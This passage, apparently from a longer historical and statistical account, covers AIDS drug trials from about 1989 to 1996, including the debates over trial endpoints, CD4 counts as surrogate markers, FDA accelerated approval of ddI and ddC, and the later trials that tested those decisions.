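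### Deaths as the measure of success

Investigators liked to measure a drug by deaths or serious infections because a drug that prevents them certainly helps patients. Laboratory tests are easier to misread. Suramin, for example, had reduced the virus without improving anyone's health. But a trial that measures deaths can succeed only if enough people in the control arm die, and activists objected to what they called "body counts". In people without symptoms, such a trial would also take many years. John James called these large, slow studies "dinosaur trials".

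Activists complained that the FDA applied the same standard to drugs with a more limited purpose. It had delayed drugs that raise blood counts because it wanted to see direct benefits to patients' health. ACT UP answered that these drugs were often meant only to raise blood counts enough for patients to take other treatments safely.

An endpoint is the event that investigators count in a trial. The group demanded "endpoints well short of death", and it also rejected progression of the infection as an endpoint whenever any treatment existed outside the trial. The second demand went too far. AZT was on sale while investigators in the ACTG 019 trial were counting how many people progressed to AIDS, so the demand would have ruled out the main American evidence on whether people without symptoms should take the drug.

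The statisticians accepted part of the demand. By 1990 they listed survival, how fast the disease progressed and changes in biological measurements as possible trial outcomes. They also wanted participants who developed an opportunistic infection to be able to join a trial of drugs against it. They did not agree that a change in CD4 count was enough to show that a drug worked.

### Trials that patients would want to join

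Random assignment could make a trial of varied patients valid, but investigators still had to persuade people to take part. Volberding admitted that many elegantly designed trials had failed because too few people joined. Researchers tended to treat recruitment as a technical problem and rule-breaking as a management problem. Smith thought patients who broke the rules had never fully accepted the trial. Douglas Richman objected that researchers were not "completely out to lunch", since they talked to their patients and relied on nurses who spent all their time with patients.

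At the 1989 symposium, Eigo proposed that every arm of every trial should help answer "a question of real importance" to people with AIDS. He argued that enough patients would then find each arm an acceptable treatment for the trial to fill. This amounted to a new version of equipoise, in which patients as well as experts must be uncertain which arm is better, patients must want to find out, and each arm must give them good care in every other respect. On those terms, patients might even accept a placebo. The San Francisco pentamidine trial fits these conditions well, since patients wanted to know which dose would prevent pneumonia and joined quickly.

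Harrington said that researchers usually discussed how to answer a question without asking who had chosen it, and that patients' questions deserved answers too. Ellenberg also started with the patients. According to the FDA, her rule was to decide first how to treat everyone as effectively as possible, and then to work out the statistical design.

One difficulty with Eigo's equipoise is that patients can become certain too soon. The small ACTG 106 study convinced thousands of people to take AZT and ddC together. If their opinion had been decisive, researchers would have had no reason to run a proper comparison. Researchers still found volunteers for ACTG 155, which made that comparison, so enough patients were still unsure or wanted to join for other reasons. Patients may also have little interest in a question whose answer will help only people who fall ill years later.

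The National Academies expected that involving patients would make trials take longer to design, but might help them recruit faster and keep more of their participants. In the early 1990s, nobody yet knew which effect was larger.

### Who was missing

In 1989 the *Los Angeles Times* compared ACTG participants with Americans who had AIDS, using NIAID documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. New York activists presented a similar comparison for women in 1991.

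| Group | Share of reported AIDS cases | Share of ACTG participants |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Latino patients (adults) | 42% | 20% |
| People who injected drugs | 28% | 11% |
| Women | 9.8% | 6.7% |

Women look better represented than the other two groups, but activists argued that the official definition of AIDS missed many of them.

Geography explained part of the gap. Five of the thirteen cities with the most AIDS cases, among them Houston, Philadelphia and Atlanta, had no ACTG site. People who lived near a site might be unable to afford the fare or find child care. Investigators rarely recruited people who injected drugs because they expected them to miss appointments, although other doctors said that those in drug treatment made good participants. Many black Americans distrusted medical research because of the Tuskegee syphilis study. In one survey of black church members, 35 percent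 agreed that AIDS might be a form of genocide.

The rules that protected people from the risks of research also kept women out of trials. Until 1986, federal trials routinely barred women of childbearing age, for fear of harming a fetus or provoking a lawsuit. The NIH changed its rules after protests, but many protocols went on excluding women, and the FDA still barred them from the earliest studies of new drugs. Some women with AIDS said investigators had turned them away even after they offered to be sterilised.

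Activists argued that these exclusions were both unfair and bad science. The scientific argument depended on whether drugs work differently in different groups, which researchers did not know. Fauci thought that testing a drug only on rich New Yorkers could show whether it acted against the virus, but that investigators would need a varied group to learn how best to use it. Ellen Cooper of the FDA pointed out that patients differ in many ways and that nobody had shown that race and sex were the differences that mattered for AIDS drugs.

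Including a few people from each group is not enough to show whether a drug works differently between groups. In 1991 researchers in the Veterans Administration's hospitals reported that AZT worked differently in white and minority patients. They had combined black and Latino patients because they had too few of either to analyse separately, and activists attacked the result as sloppy. A trial that is just large enough to detect a drug's overall effect needs about four times as many patients to detect an equally large difference in the drug's effect between two groups of equal size.

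The fiercest dispute was over ACTG 076, which tested whether AZT could stop pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. Without treatment, about 25 to 35 percent of the babies became infected. The investigators planned to give women either AZT or a placebo in the last three months of pregnancy, and then give their newborns the same for six weeks. Advocates for women with HIV, joined by some ACTG investigators, objected that the plan treated the mother mainly as a source of infection and would deny some women a drug that doctors already recommended for people with CD4 counts below 500. In September 1990 an FDA advisory committee recommended major changes. Women with AIDS or severe immune damage would get AZT instead of joining the trial, and women with moderate immune damage would learn that doctors would often recommend AZT for them if they were not pregnant. The trial kept its placebo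 arm, and in 1994 it showed that AZT reduced transmission by about two thirds.

NIH guidelines had required researchers to justify leaving women out of studies, but in 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that few studies complied. The NIH then required studies to include women and minorities, and it created a senior post for research on women's health. Children also began to enter trials sooner. The FDA had approved AZT for them only in 1990, three years after it did so for adults, but investigators began testing ddI in children soon after the adult trials started.

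The new rules did not quickly change who took part. At the end of 1991 women still made up less than 7 percent of ACTG participants, and the National Academies found little sign that groups other than gay men were joining in appreciable numbers. One reason was that the NIH paid for research but had no mandate to provide health care, which patients with no regular doctor also needed.

### Two articles in the New England Journal

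On 8 November 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two consecutive articles that endorsed much of what activists had asked for. In the first, Thomas Merigan, the Stanford researcher who had supported expanded access, praised the new partnership between patients, their advocates and investigators. He argued that every arm of a trial should be as good as the best available care and that no participant should go without treatment for opportunistic infections. He also wanted investigators to be willing to change a trial if outside evidence showed that patients would do better on a different treatment.

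The second was the statisticians' reply to ACT UP's agenda. In *Design considerations for AIDS trials*, Byar, Schoenfeld and 18 colleagues (1990) rejected the idea that participants had to be alike and called for more flexible entry criteria. They suggested running the three phases of testing at the same time and randomising patients even in Phase I. They also discussed factorial designs, in which investigators assign each patient at random twice, once to drug A or its control and once to drug B or its control. Each patient then helps to answer two questions, as long as the drugs do not interfere with each other. The statisticians still considered randomised trials the best way to judge AIDS drugs, but they asked patients and their organisations to help plan the trials.

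Medical ethicists were coming to similar views. Robert Levine, whose book had helped spread Feinstein's distinction, publicly opposed "boilerplate exclusions" based on abnormal laboratory results. He said the issue had not occurred to him until Harrington explained it.

Fauci later told Lederman and Greenspan that the old, rigid approach to trials had worked very well for other diseases but was poorly suited to HIV. Yet cancer researchers had already adopted many of the changes that activists wanted. Byar said colleagues had told him his article was not very exciting because they already knew it all. He replied that there was plenty of evidence that "if they knew it, they weren't using it".

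## Getting drugs approved on earlier evidence

By the end of 1990 the statisticians had accepted much of ACT UP's agenda, but they still did not agree that a rise in CD4 count was enough to show that a drug worked. Early approval of ddI and ddC depended on this question. Patients could get both drugs free through expanded access, but only while the manufacturers were willing to supply them. If the FDA approved the drugs, any doctor could prescribe them and insurers would generally pay. But the agency wanted evidence that a drug prevented illness or death, and the trials that could provide it would not finish until 1992.

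### Why trials that count illnesses are slow

Investigators who count illnesses learn little from participants who stay well. In any one year most people with HIV and no symptoms do stay well, so investigators need a great many of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 4 percent of untreated people develop AIDS each year and that a drug cuts this to 3 percent. The formula used earlier for the cost of cheating gives:

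n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.04 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.97] ÷ (0.04 − 0.03)² ≈ 5,300 patients per arm

After a year, about 212 people in the control arm and 159 in the drug arm would have AIDS, a difference of 53 cases among more than 10,000 participants.

Every participant has a CD4 count, however, and a drug can change it within weeks. Suppose that the drug leaves the average count 30 cells higher than in the control arm, and that the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual patients spread around the average, is 90 cells. The formula for comparing two averages gives:

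n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ d²

n = 2 × 7.84 × 8,100 ÷ 900 ≈ 140 patients per arm

Here SD is the standard deviation and d is the difference between the averages.

| Illustrative trial | Difference between the arms | Patients needed per arm | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting AIDS cases | 4% against 3% | 5,300 | One year |
| Counting AIDS cases for longer | 11.5% against 8.7% | 1,800 | Three years |
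| Measuring CD4 counts | 30 cells, SD 90 | 140 | A few months |
| Measuring CD4 counts that vary twice as much | 30 cells, SD 180 | 560 | A few months |

The contrast is smaller for people with advanced disease, who fall ill more often. The 1986 AZT trial needed only 282 patients because so many on placebo were dying.

Critics of CD4 counts often complained that they were unreliable, because a patient's reading could change with the time of day, a bad night's sleep or the laboratory that did the test. This variation matters to a doctor looking at one patient, but in a trial, random assignment spreads it over both arms. Even if it doubled the standard deviation, a trial measuring CD4 counts would need only about a tenth as many patients as the one-year trial that counted AIDS cases. The more serious objection was that a higher CD4 count might not mean better health.

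### Does a higher count mean a longer life?

A laboratory measure that stands in for illness or death is called a surrogate marker. The case for using CD4 counts this way had three steps:

1. People with lower CD4 counts fall ill sooner.
2. A drug that slows the fall in the count will therefore delay illness.
3. People who fall ill later live longer.

Pink Sheet's *Surrogate Endpoints for AIDS Drugs* reports that Anthony Fauci made roughly this argument, and called it common sense, at a September 1989 workshop of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health. The obvious alternative, the protein p24, was missing from many patients' blood, and other proteins that rise as AIDS progresses also rise in many other illnesses.

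Nobody disputed that low counts predicted illness, but Susan Ellenberg objected to judging drugs by the counts, because a marker can predict the course of a disease without showing what a treatment does to it. A drug might raise the count and do damage somewhere else. At the workshop, the statistician Thomas Fleming gave an example from heart disease. People recovering from a heart attack are more likely to die if their hearts beat irregularly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When investigators compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo, the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but more of the patients taking them died. Epstein reports that an FDA official later said the drugs had tripled the risk of sudden cardiac death.

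Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gave further examples. High doses of the hormone DES shrank prostate tumours, but men on a low dose or a placebo lived longer, almost surely because DES damaged the heart. A marker can also fail to show a benefit. Interferon gamma protected people with an inherited immune disorder from serious infections without changing the laboratory measures researchers had expected it to improve. She added that a marker suited to one class of drugs may be misleading for another that works differently. Blood pressure was accepted as a surrogate because large trials had shown that lowering it prevented strokes and heart attacks. In 1989 nobody had comparable evidence for CD4 counts, and Ellen Cooper of the FDA summed up the workshop by saying that no single marker was good enough to replace illness and death as endpoints.

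Martin Delaney thought this standard was too high for an epidemic. Project Inform asked in its newsletter how much anyone needed to know about combustion when the house was burning down. Supporters of CD4 counts also had some evidence from patients on AZT. *Surrogate markers for survival in patients with AIDS and Aids related complex* (Jacobson, Bacchetti and colleagues, 1991) looked at the 38 patients in the study who had the better outlook before treatment. Of those whose CD4 count and one other marker both responded well in the first weeks, 88 percent were alive two years later, compared with 50 percent of those who did poorly on either. But the patients who responded to AZT may have been stronger in ways that would have kept them alive anyway.

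A better test needs patients on placebo. If CD4 counts reflected everything AZT did for survival, a patient on AZT and a patient on placebo with the same count would be equally likely to die. Anastasios Tsiatis, a Harvard statistician, tested this with data from the 1986 trial. He later published the analysis with De Gruttola, Wulfsohn and colleagues in *Modeling the relationship between survival and CD4 lymphocytes in patients with AIDS*, which also included data from a trial of two doses of AZT. It found that patients whose counts rose more and then fell more slowly were less likely to die. But at every CD4 level, patients on placebo were more likely to die than patients on AZT. The rise in CD4 count explained only a small part of AZT's effect on survival.

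Both sides could use this result. Delaney thought it was enough for CD4 counts to predict a significant part of a drug's benefit. AZT's benefit was larger than the counts predicted, so a regulator who relied on them would have been too cautious about the drug. Noisy measurements may also have made the link between CD4 counts and benefit look weaker than it was. But if AZT helped patients mostly in some way other than raising CD4 counts, nobody knew whether ddI or ddC worked the same way. A drug could raise CD4 counts as much as AZT did and save far fewer lives.

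### Conditional approval

Activists in San Francisco proposed that the FDA approve drugs conditionally on surrogate markers such as CD4 counts, and withdraw a drug if the company did not go on to show that it helped patients. Companies had little reason to supply unapproved drugs generously, and conditional approval would give them one by letting them sell the drugs. John James argued that the large trials were designed to answer the wrong question. Most people who followed the research already believed that ddI probably worked, and doctors needed to know when to use it, in whom, and how toxic it was over years.

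New York activists, who had pushed for parallel track, were less enthusiastic. Mark Harrington supported surrogate markers but also wanted researchers to measure patients' quality of life and find out how HIV destroyed the immune system. David Barr feared that conditional approval, if the FDA did it badly, would leave activists unable to collect good data. The two groups partly disagreed about how much they already knew. If ddI almost certainly worked, people would die waiting for proof that added little, but if it might not work, selling it widely could make it impossible to find out.

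Conservatives and industry lobbyists who wanted less regulation liked the idea of approving drugs on earlier evidence. Henry Waxman, the liberal congressman who had objected to earlier relaxations, wrote to the FDA in April 1991 that drugs might reach the market without meeting the old standards of safety and efficacy. Delaney replied to Waxman in a furious letter. He said the policy would cover only life-threatening illnesses and drugs that had shown safety and "clear promise" on surrogate markers, and he denied that Project Inform was a dupe of the Republicans or the drug companies.

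### The February 1991 meeting

In late 1990 Cooper said she was encouraged about CD4 counts, but that researchers had not yet reached agreement. She suddenly resigned that December. Most observers concluded that she would not approve drugs on a standard she thought inadequate.

On 13 February 1991 the FDA's Antiviral Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to decide whether CD4 counts could serve as evidence. Tsiatis presented his analysis. Delaney told the panel that, desirable or not, trials that ran until enough people had died were becoming impossible, because patients would not stay in one for two or three years while newer drugs appeared. Epstein calls this more than slightly disingenuous, since Project Inform's own meetings and newsletters encouraged patients to make up their minds about experimental drugs. The prediction was also too pessimistic, at least for the next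 two years, because NIAID's main trials of ddI and ddC both finished.

Epstein writes that the committee unanimously endorsed CD4 counts for judging nucleoside analogues, the family that includes AZT, ddI and ddC. *CD4 count seen as gauge of AIDS trials* (Ezzell, 1991) describes the consensus as reluctant. The panel rejected p24. It accepted CD4 as a primary measure of whether a drug worked but not, Pink Sheet reported, as a complete surrogate. Some members worried that the decision would make it harder to tell which AIDS drug was best. Limiting the endorsement to one family of drugs fits Ellenberg's warning about drugs that work differently. In November, the committee met with a second panel and refused to extend the policy to other types of HIV drug.

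Cooper watched the meeting from the audience. Near the end she warned Delaney that activists could do themselves more harm than good. Barr admitted that they might find in a year that they had made a mistake, but said that "the choice on the other side is no treatment".

### The vote on ddI

Bristol-Myers Squibb, the maker of ddI, applied for approval that spring. The committee met on 18 July 1991, less than three and a half months after the FDA received the application. David Kessler, the new FDA commissioner, called the meeting a "milestone in drug review" in his opening remarks (Kessler 1991).

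The company's thin evidence came mostly from 170 patients in early safety trials, whom it compared with people who had taken a placebo in older AZT studies. In 22 percent of the 170, the CD4 count had risen by half and stayed there for four weeks. The committee was unconvinced. On the second day, FDA officials took the unusual step of presenting figures from NIAID's unfinished trials, which compared ddI with AZT in people who had already been taking AZT. Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers Squibb's Videx (ddI) Recommended for Approval in Treating AIDS in Adults* reports that the average count had risen from 120 to 151 by week 12 in one ddI arm and from 106 to 128 by week 24 in the other. In the AZT arm it had fallen from 107 to 89. The three arms had 412 patients, or about 137 each, very close to the number in the worked example.

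The committee recommended approval by five votes to two, with one abstention, but only for adults and children who could not tolerate AZT or were no longer helped by it. The limit was sensible because the comparison was with continuing AZT in patients who had already been taking it for months. Donald Abrams, who voted yes, later said he had been representing the doctors and patients of San Francisco, who wanted the drug. Paul Meier, a statistician at the University of Chicago, voted yes reluctantly and worried that the panel was "ratcheting down" a good standard.

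Several committee members had wanted to make the approval conditional on the final results. David Feigal, a member from the University of California at San Diego, raised the idea, and the committee asked Kessler about it. He said the agency was working on a way to do this but "it's not out yet", and that he was not urging it on them. The committee settled for ordinary approval and asked to see the data again when the trials ended. The FDA approved ddI in October.

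Deborah Cotton of Harvard Medical School, one of the two who voted no, called the decision a "rush to judgment", according to BioWorld. She feared that people would leave the trials once they could get ddI on prescription, but this proved unfounded. She also thought the decision would encourage other companies to apply with inadequate data. That concern was better founded, because the next application, which reached the committee nine months later, rested on weaker evidence.

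### ACTG 106 and the vote on ddC

The evidence for ddC began with ACTG 106, the small dose-finding study that had led thousands of patients to buy bootleg ddC from buyers clubs. Margaret Fischl in Miami and Douglas Richman in San Diego had randomly assigned its 56 patients to six doses of the AZT-ddC combination, about nine patients per dose, and followed them for an average of 40 weeks. The main dangers were liver damage from AZT and nerve damage in the hands and feet from ddC.

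The rise of about 120 cells on the higher doses was striking, since AZT had raised counts by 71 and 46 cells in the two trials that De Gruttola and colleagues analysed. But patients differ from one trial to the next, and nobody in ACTG 106 took AZT alone, so the study could not show how much ddC had added. Fischl, Richman and their co-authors urged caution in interpreting the results, though they thought the difference from earlier studies was noteworthy.

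The committee met again on 20 and 21 April 1992, and Kessler attended both days. It first reviewed the finished ddI trial and decided by seven votes to two that the drug benefited patients, although it had not lengthened their lives. It then considered Hoffmann-La Roche's request to approve ddC on its own for people who could not take AZT or were no longer helped by it. Members rejected the request because they found none of the company's evidence for that use convincing.

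The committee still had to consider ddC in combination with AZT. It had ACTG 106 and a study from Burroughs Wellcome, the maker of AZT, both of which found higher CD4 counts in patients who took the two drugs. Burroughs Wellcome had been slow to cooperate in testing AZT with competitors' drugs, but it stood to gain if doctors prescribed ddC only alongside AZT. The committee recommended the combination by eight votes to three according to Epstein, or eight to two according to BioWorld. Fred Valentine of New York University said the height and duration of the CD4 rises had impressed him, and that proper trials of the combination were under way. Abrams said those trials involved 4,300 patients and would show whether the combination helped people.

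Others felt pushed toward approval. Monto Ho of the University of Pittsburgh said that both the FDA and the community had pressured the panel to approve drugs as quickly as possible. BioWorld reported that Mark Smith of the Kaiser Family Foundation complained that the agency was manipulating its advisers and doubted that the data they needed would ever arrive. Cotton voted no again. She said that the FDA had asked the committee to "pound" the data into a scientific conclusion. She feared that relying on surrogate markers would leave doctors with many drugs and no way of telling which was best, and that by 2000 they might look back and wish they had been more rational.

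The FDA approved the combination on 22 June 1992 for adults with CD4 counts below 300. Roche acknowledged that no study had yet shown that it prevented infections or lengthened lives.

### The accelerated approval rule

The FDA had proposed its new rule for "accelerated" approval on 15 April, five days before the ddC meeting. According to Feigal, who by then ran the agency's antiviral division, Kessler wanted officials to think of these approvals as conditional but avoided the word in case insurers used it as a reason not to pay.

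The final rule appeared on 11 December 1992 and took effect a month later. Code of Federal Regulations' *Accelerated Approval of New Drugs for Serious or Life-Threatening Illnesses* (2011) and FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992) set out its terms. The FDA may approve a drug early if it meets these conditions:

- The drug treats a serious or life-threatening illness.
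- It gives patients a "meaningful therapeutic benefit" over existing treatments, for example by helping people who cannot tolerate those treatments or do not respond to them.
- Adequate and well-controlled trials show an effect on a surrogate marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The evidence for that link may come from studies of populations, from other treatments or from the biology of the disease. An effect on patients' health short of preventing death or irreversible harm also qualifies.
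- Where doubt remains, the company must study the drug further to "verify and describe its clinical benefit". These trials must also be adequate and well controlled, and the company must carry them out with due diligence. The FDA expected that they would usually be under way already.

A company must also send the FDA its advertisements before using them. The rule has a separate route for drugs that are safe only if the FDA restricts who may supply them or how they are supplied.

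The FDA can withdraw its approval through a faster procedure than usual on any of six grounds:

- the later trials fail to confirm a benefit;
- the company does not pursue those trials diligently;
- the restrictions on a drug's use prove inadequate to keep patients safe;
- the company ignores those restrictions;
- its advertising is false or misleading;
- other evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective.

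One critic told the FDA that the rule would allow belief to replace evidence. The 1962 law requires substantial evidence that a drug has the effect its label describes, and the critic thought this meant an effect on patients' health. The FDA replied that the company would still need controlled trials, but that the label would describe the drug's effect on the marker. It had approved blood-pressure drugs this way for years without waiting for proof that each one prevented strokes. This reply answers the legal objection better than the medical one, because the FDA conceded that the evidence linking blood pressure to strokes was very good, and accelerated approval was for markers with weaker support. The FDA also cited the heart-rhythm drugs as a reason for caution and accepted that "reasonably likely" would always be a matter of judgment.

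At the April meeting, Kessler told the committee that accelerated approval "does not represent a change in FDA's traditional standard", according to Pink Sheet. He also said, according to BioWorld, that the agency would now "accept less data" for life-threatening diseases than it might like. These statements are compatible only if the traditional standard had always varied with how sick the patients were, which was Kessler's view.

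Committee members kept returning to whether the FDA would really withdraw a drug. Smith asked, "Can we put the genie back in the bottle?" Kessler said that the agency might pull a drug or return it to expanded access, and that if a company failed to show a benefit within a reasonable time, the agency would act almost as if the drug had none. Epstein doubts that the politics would have allowed the FDA to remove one of only three approved drugs against HIV. Pink Sheet's *Roche's Hivid (ddC) Is Equivalent to ddI as Monotherapy* reports that the committee recommended rescinding the approval of ddC with AZT the following year.

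The rule is still in force, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, and FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* now lists the markers the agency has accepted. But ddI and ddC were poor tests of the rule's main safeguard, the requirement that companies confirm a drug's benefit in trials after approval. The FDA noted that it had approved both drugs under its existing procedures, after the companies agreed to quick withdrawal if the drugs failed. NIAID was already running the trials that would check the results, and they were nearly complete. It was still unknown whether a company would hurry to finish a trial that might take its drug off the market, and the rule required diligence without setting a deadline.

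Barr had worried about this loss of data. Some of the New York activists had formed the Treatment Action Group in 1992. When the FDA approved d4T under the rule in 1994, the group wrote in *Stavudine for Everyone* that the guidelines they had fought for now "haunted" them. The advisory panel had said that d4T probably helped, but it could not say which patients it helped.

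## Checking whether the early evidence was right

The advisers who backed ddI and ddC in 1991 and 1992 were betting that patients whose CD4 counts rose would live longer or stay healthier. Between 1993 and 1996, investigators finished the first trials that could test this bet. They also tested the older bet that AZT would help people who had HIV but no symptoms.

### AZT for people without symptoms

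Paul Volberding and his colleagues reported the results of ACTG 019 in *Zidovudine in asymptomatic human immunodeficiency virus infection* (1990). They had randomly assigned 1,338 people with CD4 counts below 500 to take a placebo, 500 milligrams of AZT a day, or 1,500 milligrams a day. After an average of 55 weeks, 33 of the 428 people on placebo had developed AIDS, compared with 11 of the 453 on the lower dose and 14 of the 457 on the higher one. The researchers called AZT safe and effective for this group, but said only further study could show whether it would lengthen lives.

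On these figures, about 19 people had to take the lower dose for a year to delay one case of AIDS. Ellen Cooper of the FDA doubted whether this justified giving AZT to hundreds of thousands of fairly healthy people, but the agency extended its approval to them in March 1990. Epstein estimates that this multiplied Burroughs Wellcome's potential American market more than tenfold. Project Inform had already asked whether everyone with HIV should start AZT at once, whatever their CD4 count.

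Researchers in Britain, Ireland and France were running a similar trial, Concorde, and thought the American results left the main question open. Jean-Pierre Aboulker, who led the French side, said the data did not justify a firm recommendation to take AZT. The Americans felt they had to stop their trial. Martin Hirsch, who sat on the ACTG's executive committee, said that if they had withheld the result, "we would have been strung up on trees". The Concorde investigators kept their placebo arm, but from October 1989 they let doctors give AZT to participants whose CD4 counts stayed below 500.

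*Concorde* (1994) reports the trial's full results. The trial randomly assigned 877 people to start taking 1,000 milligrams of AZT a day immediately. Another 872 took a placebo and started AZT only if they fell ill or, after the 1989 change, if their doctor was worried about their CD4 count. Half of the participants were in the trial for more than 3.3 years. Almost half of the deferred arm eventually took AZT, but the arm as a whole was on it for only 16 percent of the time before illness, compared with 81 percent in the immediate arm.

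| Outcome in Concorde | AZT immediately (877 people) | AZT later (872 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median change in CD4 count after three months | +20 | −9 |
| Alive after three years | 92% | 94% |
| AIDS or death within three years | 18% | 18% |
| AIDS-related complex, AIDS or death within three years | 29% | 32% |
| Deaths during the whole trial | 96 | 76 |
| Stopped the trial capsules because of side effects | 99 | 38 |

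The difference in survival would arise by chance about one time in eight, so it does not show that early AZT shortened lives. Some of the extra deaths in the immediate arm came from overdoses, accidents and other causes unrelated to HIV.

Both trials can be sound because they compared different things over different periods. In ACTG 019, Volberding's team compared AZT with no AZT for about a year, while the Concorde team compared starting it immediately with starting it later over more than three years. *Concorde* reports that when the investigators reanalysed their data to match ACTG 019, 24 of 505 people in the immediate arm had become seriously ill or died within 55 weeks, against 37 of 509 in the deferred arm. This difference is in the same direction as ACTG 019's result, though it could be due to chance. The early benefit then faded, probably in part because HIV became resistant to the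 drug.

A simple example shows how a real benefit can become hard to see. Suppose that 8 percent of untreated people develop AIDS each year, and that AZT halves this risk for one year and then stops working. The formula used earlier for the cost of cheating gives:

| Time since the start | AIDS without AZT | AIDS with AZT | Patients needed per arm to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8.0% | 4.0% | 550 |
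| Two years | 15.4% | 11.7% | 1,350 |
| Three years | 22.1% | 18.7% | 2,220 |

A trial of Concorde's size would probably detect this benefit after one year and miss it after three. The gap in Concorde could also close because people in the deferred arm could take AZT later and get their own year of benefit.

The longer follow-up of ACTG 019 fits this account. *The duration of zidovudine benefit in persons with asymptomatic HIV infection* reports on 1,565 people followed for up to four and a half years. AZT delayed AIDS, but this benefit shrank over time, and people who had started AZT early lived no longer than those who had started on placebo.

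### What Concorde did to the CD4 count

The immediate arm kept a lead of about 30 CD4 cells for at least three years. As in the previous section's worked example, a trial with 140 patients per arm could detect that difference in a few months, and its investigators would have concluded that early AZT worked. The Concorde paper noted that the trial might have stopped early with a false positive if it had judged the drug by how long patients took to reach a low CD4 count. Ellenberg wrote that the result raised more doubts about using the count to judge drugs.

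John James of *AIDS Treatment News* objected that the first report had compared only the median counts of the two arms. He wanted to know whether the patients whose counts rose had done better. The answer would be useful to a doctor, but a regulator needs to know whether a drug that raises counts more than its rival also keeps more people well, and in Concorde it did not.

Critics had better grounds for attacking the dose, which was twice what American doctors were prescribing by 1993. They also pointed out that 282 people in the deferred arm had chosen to take AZT before they became ill, which could have hidden a benefit of starting early. The investigators replied that these people had taken little AZT before falling ill. Representatives of Wellcome, which made AZT, sat on the coordinating committee and refused to endorse the report.

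Epstein found that most people read Concorde according to what they already believed. The results gave little support to either extreme among the activists, whether Project Inform's suggestion that everyone might start AZT immediately or the claim of some New York activists that it was poison. Hundreds of people had taken a high dose for years, and fewer than 2 percent of those assigned to start immediately developed severe anaemia in the first year.

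In June 1993 an NIH panel advised people without symptoms whose CD4 counts were between 300 and 500 to start AZT, but also called waiting "an equally valid option". In Ontario the number of people starting the drug fell by 45 percent in the months after Concorde's first report. Some of those who did not start had symptoms, although the evidence that AZT helped people with advanced disease had not changed.

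The Concorde paper had said that researchers would need to reopen the question if better drugs arrived. But according to *When to start antiretroviral treatment*, the result left many scientists and activists reluctant to endorse early treatment into the early 2000s. American guidelines lowered the CD4 threshold for starting treatment to 200 in 2003, later raised it, and removed it in 2013. *Effect of immediate initiation of antiretroviral therapy* describes the START trial, which enrolled 4,685 people with counts above 500. Half started modern combinations at once, and the others waited until their counts fell to 350 or they became ill. By May 2015, when the monitoring board judged that the trial had answered its question, 42 people in the immediate group had died or become seriously ill, compared with 96 of those who waited, so early treatment did help when the drugs kept working.

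### Adding ddC to AZT

ACTG 155 compared AZT alone, ddC alone and the combination of the two, which the FDA had approved in 1992. Its 1,001 patients had all taken AZT before, and had either symptoms and a CD4 count of 300 or less, or no symptoms and a count of 200 or less (Fischl, Stanley and colleagues, 1995, *Combination and monotherapy with zidovudine and zalcitabine*).

Margaret Fischl presented the results in June 1993 at the international AIDS conference in Berlin. Forty-two percent of the patients on AZT alone had died or become seriously ill, as had 43 percent on ddC alone and 39 percent on both. CD4 counts had risen more on the combination, but the differences in death and serious illness were well within the range of chance. Fischl emphasised that the combination had done better among patients who started with CD4 counts between 150 and 300. NIAID issued a press release with the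 same emphasis, then withdrew it and replaced it with a more sober one. David Barr, who had urged the FDA's advisers in 1991 to accept CD4 counts, shouted at Fischl, "You have staked your career on these drugs. I have staked my life."

The activists objected on statistical as well as personal grounds. If investigators divide patients into three groups and test each one separately, a useless drug has about a 14 percent chance of appearing to work in at least one group, compared with 5 percent in a single test. Fischl and her colleagues replied that they had chosen the groups before anyone had looked at the main results, which rules out the worst abuse, choosing groups to fit those results. Mark Harrington answered that the group with the supposed benefit also had the fewest illnesses, so its result was the least reliable.

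The investigators also analyzed the data without counting patients beyond two months after they stopped treatment, and in that analysis the combination worked. Hirsch defended the method, arguing that doctors want to know what a drug does while a patient is taking it. But people who stop a drug are often sicker than those who continue, so leaving them out can make the arm with more side effects look healthier than it is. The investigators themselves warned that the method was biased.

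Pink Sheet reported that at the meeting where the FDA's advisers recommended withdrawing approval for the combination, Barr told them to raise their standards and "hold the companies' feet to the fire".

Larger trials then changed the conclusions again. Delta, run mostly in Europe, compared AZT alone with AZT plus ddI or ddC. ACTG 175 made the same comparisons and added an arm that took ddI alone. NIAID's community programme ran a third comparison in people with AIDS or CD4 counts below 200, reported in *Zidovudine alone or in combination with didanosine or zalcitabine in HIV-infected patients* (Saravolatz, Winslow and colleagues, 1996).

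| Trial | Patients | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| ACTG 155 | 1,001, all of whom had taken AZT | No clear benefit from adding ddC |
| Delta | 3,207, about two thirds new to AZT | Adding ddI cut deaths by about a third, and adding ddC by about a fifth |
| ACTG 175 | 2,467 with counts between 200 and 500 | Deaths on AZT with ddI, or on ddI alone, ran at about half the rate on AZT alone |
| Saravolatz and colleagues | 1,102 with advanced disease | Neither combination appeared to prolong life |

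BioWorld reported that Anthony Fauci called ACTG 175 the first conclusive evidence that antiviral drugs could reduce deaths among people with intermediate-stage infection and no symptoms.

Delta's results help explain ACTG 155. Among people who had never taken AZT, adding ddC cut deaths by about a third. Among those who had, it cut deaths by about a tenth, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fischl and her colleagues had suggested that the virus in ACTG 155's patients might already be resistant to AZT, so that the trial in effect tested ddC alone. They were probably right, though their analysis by CD4 count was weak evidence. The rise in CD4 counts had pointed to a real benefit, but mostly for patients unlike those ACTG 155 enrolled.

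*Zidovudine, didanosine, and zalcitabine in the treatment of HIV infection* (1999) pooled data from the trials. Nine trials with 7,722 people confirmed that starting AZT early did not lengthen life. Six trials with 7,700 people confirmed that adding a second drug to AZT did lengthen life, and that ddI was a better second drug than zalcitabine.

### The dispute over saquinavir

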